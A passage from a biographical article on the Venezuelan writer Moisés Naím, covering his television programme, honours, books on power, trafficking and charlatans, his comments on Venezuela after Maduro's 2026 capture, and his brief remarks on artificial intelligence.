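From July 2012 the programme also made reports with *Americas Quarterly*, a policy journal. The first was on gay rights in Latin America, and AS/COA's *AQ Kicks off Collaboration with Efecto Naím* summarizes its finding that the region pioneered legislation but lagged in social acceptance. The report is a good example of how Naím uses the format, since specialists already knew the story but most viewers found it surprising.

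AS/COA, the business and policy organization that publishes *Americas Quarterly*, estimated in *AQ to Be Featured on Efecto Naím* that the program had an audience of over 10 million on Sunday evenings in seven countries, including the United States. The organization was announcing its own partnership with the program and did not explain the estimate, so the true figure could be much lower.

The programme won an Emmy in 2018, according to a biography by the Spanish bank Santander, which does not give the category. A documentary based on Naím's book *Illicit* won a separate Emmy in 2010. It is unclear whether *Efecto Naím* is still on the air. His Carnegie profile describes it in the present tense but gives no date for a recent episode.

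### Honours and boards

Naím's main personal honour is the Ortega y Gasset prize, which he received in 2011 for his career. Carnegie calls it the most prestigious award in Spanish journalism. *El País*, which gives the prize, was already publishing his column when he won.

The British magazine *Prospect* named Naím among the world's leading thinkers in 2013. The Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute, a Swiss think tank, put him in its top 100 global thought leaders in 2014 and several other years. *No hay nadie a cargo* (Ramírez, 2015) links the institute's recognition to *The End of Power*. Naím holds an honorary doctorate in international affairs from American University in Washington and is an honorary member of Venezuela's Academy of Economic Sciences.

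He founded and chairs the Group of Fifty, or G50, which brings together Latin American business leaders. He has sat on the boards of non-profits including the National Endowment for Democracy, which the United States Congress funds to support democratic groups abroad; the International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars; Population Action International; and George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

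Naím's company directorships have included AES, an American electricity company, and FEMSA, a Mexican drinks and retail group. His role at AES is relevant to his recent articles on energy because the company builds power plants and so has a stake in which energy sources governments favour.

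## The main books and what they argue about power

Naím had been a minister in a government that had the formal authority to change policy but often could not make the changes last. In *Paper Tigers and Minotaurs* he blamed this mainly on Venezuela's weak institutions. From 2005 he looked for causes that weaken governments everywhere, and later for ways some rulers escape them.

### *Illicit*

*Illicit* (2005) explains why governments keep losing to smugglers. Naím had tried out the argument two years earlier in a *Foreign Policy* article, "The Five Wars of Globalization", about the illegal trade in drugs, arms, people, intellectual property and money.

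In the 1990s, governments cut tariffs and lifted exchange controls, while mobile phones and the internet made it cheap to arrange a deal across several countries. Traffickers gained at least as much from these changes as honest exporters did. Naím had helped to open Venezuela's economy as part of a government that let anyone buy dollars and send them abroad. That freedom is as useful to someone laundering drug money as it is to an importer.

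Traffickers are also better organized for this trade than the police are for stopping it. A police force has to stop at the border, follow its own country's law and work within a budget that politicians set in advance. A trafficking network can do without a headquarters, and when police arrest a courier or close a route, someone else takes over the business. Many networks specialize in smuggling rather than in one product, so an agency that deals only with drugs sees only part of what they do. Enforcement also tends to raise the price of whatever gets through, which attracts new traffickers, and the profits pay for bribes. Naím therefore wanted governments to pursue fewer targets, and to legalize some of the less harmful trade so that they could concentrate on the worst.

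The political scientist Peter Andreas objected in *Illicit Globalization* (2011) that smuggling is very old and that states never fully controlled their borders. This is a good objection to the idea that traffickers have only recently gained an advantage over states, especially since nobody has reliable long-run figures for a trade whose participants hide it. It is a weaker objection to Naím's explanation of why a network can outmanoeuvre a bureaucracy, which he later applied to much more than crime.

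### *The End of Power*

In *The End of Power* (2013), Naím defines power as the ability to direct or prevent what other people and groups do, now or in the future. Someone can exercise it in four ways, which the book blogger Mal Warwick lists as muscle (coercion), code (obligation), pitch (persuasion) and reward (inducement). An army relies mostly on muscle, a church on code, an advertiser on pitch and an employer on reward.

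This definition explains how people use power, but not how they keep it. Naím explained that with an idea from industrial economics, which he had taught at IESA. Economists say that a firm can keep high profits only if something stops rivals from entering its market, such as a patent or the cost of building a factory. Naím thought the same applied to parties, armies and churches. In a 2013 interview summarized by the Carnegie Endowment, he said that anyone with power needs something special to shield them from competitors. His thesis, the decay of power, is that these shields are failing, so power has become easier to get, harder to use and easier to lose.

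He attributed this to three revolutions, which he named More, Mobility and Mentality. In an extract in Reason magazine, he granted that the end of the Cold War and the arrival of the internet had helped small challengers, but thought these deeper changes in how people live also mattered.

The More revolution is the growth in the number of people, countries, companies and goods, and in life expectancy and living standards. It overwhelms the barriers because larger, healthier and richer populations are harder to control. A government that could once keep control by policing a few cities or buying the loyalty of a few prominent people now has to deal with millions who have the means to organize.

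The Mobility revolution lets people and money get around the barriers by leaving. Barriers often depend on a captive audience, and Americas Quarterly named the end of captive audiences as one of the book's main themes. The flight of savings from Venezuela in the early 1980s was an early example. The government still had full legal authority over its banks, but much less control over where people kept their money.

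The Mentality revolution is the change in what people expect and will put up with. Naím's favourite example, which he used in *Why Power Is Decaying in the Modern World*, was that divorce was soaring among elderly Indians and that women were starting most of the cases. Custom, rather than any law or army, had kept these women from leaving before, and custom works only while people accept it.

Some of Naím's best evidence came from politics and war. In 2012 only four of the 34 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had a government with an absolute majority in parliament. He also cited the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, who found that the weaker side won 12 percent of unequal wars between 1800 and 1849 but 55 percent between 1950 and 1998. In business, he argued that hedge funds had become the main challengers to the big banks because they had comparable resources and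 could "move faster with far more flexibility", as quoted by E-International Relations.

Naím called the small challengers "micropowers". He welcomed much of what they did but worried that they were better at blocking than at governing. He said the protest movements of the time had likewise disrupted the existing system without organizing a solution.

In January 2015 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, chose *The End of Power* as the first title for his online book club and brought it many new readers. The endorsement was odd because Zuckerberg controlled a company with more than a billion users and was buying up its rivals.

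### Was power really decaying?

The main objection to *The End of Power* is that power was becoming more concentrated among the very rich, a few technology companies and some strong states. Facebook is a fair example. Kirkus Reviews found the analysis intriguing but "not entirely convincing". Publishers Weekly observed that the status quo had often proved more resistant to change than the recent protest movements suggested.

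Naím answered that the people at the top keep changing. *Power Failure?*, a review in the *Journal of Democracy*, gives the example of the Indian industrialist Anil Ambani, who gained more wealth than any other billionaire between 2007 and 2008 and lost the most in 2009. Ambani later told a London court that his net worth was zero. But his brother Mukesh remained one of the richest people in the world, and billionaires as a group could own more every year even if all the individuals changed. Naím had good evidence that powerful people were less secure, but much less evidence that power itself was spreading out.

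China was a harder case for the book's argument, because Xi Jinping became president in the month it came out and later abolished the limit on how many terms he could serve. In a late 2023 column, Naím recalled that ten years earlier "we" had believed the country was by then led by a committee rather than one man.

### *The Revenge of Power*

Naím took up the objection about strong states in *The Revenge of Power* (2022). The book is about leaders who win a more or less fair election and then make themselves very hard to remove. The Spanish bookseller Marcial Pons describes them as not satisfied with limited, dependent power, and says they have learned to exploit migration, middle-class insecurity, identity politics and social media.

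Naím called their methods the three Ps. Populism, in his sense, means dividing a country into a noble people and a corrupt elite, and blaming the elite for everything. Polarization extends that division into every part of life, until supporters would rather forgive their leader anything than let the other side win. Post-truth goes further than lying and is meant to make people doubt that anyone can tell true from false. The methods reinforce each other. A voter who believes that the opposition is an enemy and that all news is propaganda has little reason to care when a newspaper reports that the president has packed the courts.

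A leader who openly abolished the courts would still meet resistance, so these rulers act covertly. In a recent column, Naím called this a coup in slow motion, by politicians who dismantle day by day what they pretend to protect. In El Salvador, for example, Nayib Bukele's party used its legislative majority in 2021 to replace the judges of the constitutional chamber. The new judges then ruled that he could run again, although the constitution had long been understood to forbid it. Each step had a legal form, and together they removed the main limit on his power.

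Naím applied the theory to leaders of very different beliefs. In a *Letras Libres* review collected under *Otros Medios*, Gisela Kozak Rovero names Bukele, Narendra Modi of India, Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua and Viktor Orbán of Hungary, and notes that their ideology matters less to Naím than their shared methods. Focusing on methods makes it easier to see what left-wing and right-wing autocrats have in common, but is less useful for judging how authoritarian each leader has become, since Ortega has jailed his main rivals while Modi lost his parliamentary majority in the 2024 election.

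Kozak Rovero says the new autocrats have put an end to the end of power, but this overstates the conflict between the two books. *The End of Power* had already warned that the decay of power would help demagogues who exploit people's frustration with governments that cannot act. Naím called them "terrible simplifiers", a phrase he took from the historian Jacob Burckhardt. He also gives the same explanation in both books for how such people win power. An outsider with a television show or a large online following can now defeat an established party because the barriers that protected the party have weakened.

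The two books are hard to reconcile on whether power has become easier to lose. Hugo Chávez governed Venezuela for fourteen years, until he died, and Vladimir Putin has dominated Russia since 2000. Their success can't be a reaction to a trend that Naím described in 2013, because both had been entrenching themselves for more than a decade by then. The best way to reconcile the books is to narrow the first one's claim. Power has become easier to lose where independent officials count the votes and judges can rule against the government, but much less so where a ruler has taken control of the vote count and the courts. This position is sensible but narrower than the claim in the 2013 subtitle, which ran from boardrooms to battlefields and churches to states. Together, the books also risk explaining any outcome, because a leader's fall can be counted as decay and survival as revenge.

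Naím stands by the first book. In May 2026 he told Pablo Blázquez, in *Democracy does not disappear overnight; it is first hollowed out from within* (2026), that current events confirmed it. He acknowledged that the United States, China, Russia and the big technology and financial companies hold formidable concentrations of power, but said they were "no longer omnipotent". Here he concedes most of what the reviewers had said, and few of them would have claimed that any state was ever omnipotent.

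### The Lagos paradox

In early 2025 Naím returned to the decay of power in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "Why everyone thinks their government has failed", which asked why ruling parties had done so badly in 2024. The Conservatives lost heavily in Britain, Japan's Liberal Democrats lost their majority in the lower house, and South Africa's African National Congress lost its majority for the first time since apartheid. The Signal's *Hard to pin down* (2025) confirms what he had written in his column about the developed world, where twelve democracies voted in 2024. Voters punished governments of the left and right, whether competent or incompetent. Naím asked how all these voters could be wrong, and how they could all be right when their governments differed so much.

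His answer came from a conversation with Ricardo Lagos, president of Chile from 2000 to 2006. Lagos's government had built hundreds of houses in a poor district outside Santiago, with reliable water, electricity and health care, and the district then voted for the opposition. When Lagos went to ask why, a neighbour told him that the houses were nice, but "we don't have any parking". Public housing in Chile had never included parking because its residents had not owned cars, but they were now getting richer and wanted what richer people had.

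In what Naím called the Lagos paradox, a government improves people's lives, but their expectations rise faster than its ability to meet them, and they become less satisfied than before. Their discontent makes the country harder to govern, which makes the government look even worse. Samuel Huntington, the co-founder of *Foreign Policy*, had described something similar in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), but only in developing countries, because he assumed that voters in rich democracies were well off enough to be patient. Naím suggested that social media had ended their patience by constantly showing people who is better off, and by showing the disappointed how many others feel the same. He credited Martin Gurri's *The Revolt of the Public* (2014) with much of this argument, but thought Gurri had not foreseen how well populists would use the same technology.

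In the terms of the earlier books, the essay is mostly about the Mentality revolution, with the three Ps following from it. It is more tentative than either book, and Naím admits that surveys rarely measure expectations. He blames expectations mainly because he finds it "hard to think of a global reason" why all governments should be getting worse at once. But he mentions two such reasons himself, the inflation that followed the pandemic and the ageing of populations almost everywhere, which forces states to spend more just to maintain services.

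A December 2024 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment questions whether 2024 was unusually bad for incumbents. They had been doing badly for years, and in Latin America sitting presidents had lost every election but one between 2018 and 2023. This may support Naím's argument, since slowly rising expectations should produce a longer run of defeats than a burst of inflation would. However, the commentary blames the 2008 financial crisis and poor government during the pandemic, which are failures to deliver rather than rising expectations.

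Chile does not fit the theory well. Lagos lost that district, but Michelle Bachelet, his coalition's candidate, won the presidential election at the end of his term. The parking spaces show how a government can do a good job and get no thanks for it, but not that governments usually lose national elections as a result.

### Fiction, columns and *Charlatans*

Naím has also written a novel, *Two Spies in Caracas*, which came out in Spanish in 2018 and in English in 2021. An American and a Cuban agent compete for influence in Venezuela and fall in love while Chávez takes over the country. Naím uses the story to show Cuban involvement from the inside, although a novel cannot be evidence for it.

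*Lo que nos está pasando* ("What is happening to us", 2024) collects 121 of Naím's short articles. According to EFE, they date from 2016 to 2023, and Naím attributes the anxiety of those years to people not knowing what is happening to them. The idea comes from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, whom Naím has quoted on this point.

He wrote *Charlatans* (2025) with Quico Toro, a Venezuelan journalist and political scientist who founded the website Caracas Chronicles. According to Kirkus Reviews, they define charlatans as people who convince others "to do things that go against their own self-interest". Their cases range from Charles Ponzi's investment scheme in the 1920s to the collapsed cryptocurrency companies Celsius and FTX. The book also covers televangelists, Trump University and Mehmet Oz, the television doctor who now runs the American government's health insurance programmes.

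Naím and Toro argue that swindlers are using old tricks on a new scale. A swindler once had to find victims one at a time, but can now reach millions online and let the most credulous identify themselves. Penguin Random House stresses the contrast between fast swindlers and slow institutions. Naím made essentially the same argument about smuggling in *Illicit*.

Critics liked the stories in *Charlatans* better than its advice. Publishers Weekly called the book "sharp and disturbing". William Rice (2025), in the *Washington Independent Review of Books*, found it "timely, often witty" and was glad that it covered con men other than Trump. Kirkus Reviews described its recommendations, essentially to think slowly and distrust one's gut, as "hardly groundbreaking".

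The definition is also harder to apply to politics than to finance. An investor who put money into FTX can see the loss in the account balance. Whether a voter has acted against his own interest depends on what he wanted, and a person who votes for a populist may care more about immigration or national pride than about his income. The book may still be right about how populists gain trust, but the definition alone doesn't show that their voters were cheated.

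### Trump, Chávez and the fall of Maduro

Naím has compared Trump with Chávez for years. According to the G50, *Americas Quarterly* asked him in a 2017 interview about *El Comandante*, a television drama on Chávez's life, whether the comparison held. He told Blázquez that the two men share audacity, cruelty, charisma and an instinctive use of the media. He said that they are most alike in their narcissism and that it drives their decisions.

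The three Ps support the comparison better than narcissism does. Naím's books are persuasive because they focus on methods that anyone can copy rather than on personality, and many vain politicians have left the courts alone. The comparison also needs to account for the differences between the two countries' institutions. Chávez had a new constitution within a year of taking office, which no American president could hope for.

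On 3 January 2026, American special forces seized Nicolás Maduro at his compound in Caracas. Morales-Arilla (2026) reports in *How Machado Can Steer Venezuela Toward Democracy* that within hours Maduro was on a warship, on his way to face narcoterrorism charges in New York. Naím had written eleven months earlier that Washington would largely decide Venezuela's future, though he is unlikely to have meant a military raid.

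His first reaction was joy. He told the journalist Ari Shapiro, in *The Venezuela expert I most wanted to hear from*, that Maduro's rule had been "a long national tragedy". But he immediately added that he feared the same repressive apparatus would carry on under new faces and that Washington would feel free to govern Venezuela by fiat. Most of the parallels he drew were discouraging, such as Iraq and Libya, where removing the ruler had been the easy part. He preferred the negotiated transitions of Chile and Spain, and advised the opposition leader María Corina Machado to seek a constitutional transition with a time limit, credible elections and the release of all political prisoners. Asked about the law, he pointed to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force and its exceptions, but didn't say outright whether the raid was illegal.

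The first fear was soon justified when Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with the support of the army and the security services. By May, Naím was describing to Blázquez a "strange cohabitation" between the White House and the presidential palace in Caracas. He welcomed the effort to revive the oil industry but was troubled by how slowly political prisoners were being freed. Venezuela supports the second book's theory of power more than the first's. Chávez's movement kept control through an economic collapse and the departure of nearly eight million people. It took a foreign army to remove its leader, and the rest of the government stayed in place.

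### Artificial intelligence

Naím has said less about artificial intelligence than about any of these subjects, and mostly in interviews. The best-known remark attributed to him, that power will shift from geography to AI, is a summary in GZERO Media's *Crisis Recovery*, which carries his conversation with Ian Bremmer at Davos in May 2022. In the transcript he says only that power will "continue to be concentrated in algorithms and leaders and their followers", and that nobody knows which industries or places will anchor it. When Bremmer asked whether AI would centralize power, he answered that it would both centralize and disperse it, like any double-edged technology. In 2024 he told EFE that he was enthusiastic about its uses in health and education but feared its use in propaganda, and that some state regulation was indispensable even if innovation would always move faster. He discussed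 its demand for energy in *Linkiesta* in October 2025. In May 2026 he told Blázquez that no one truly knows where AI is leading, and wondered whether it would "also amplify our irresponsibility". His own theory suggests a more specific question, which he has yet to answer at length: whether AI lowers the barriers that protect the powerful, by giving small groups abilities that once required a large organization, or raises them, because so few companies can afford to build the best systems.
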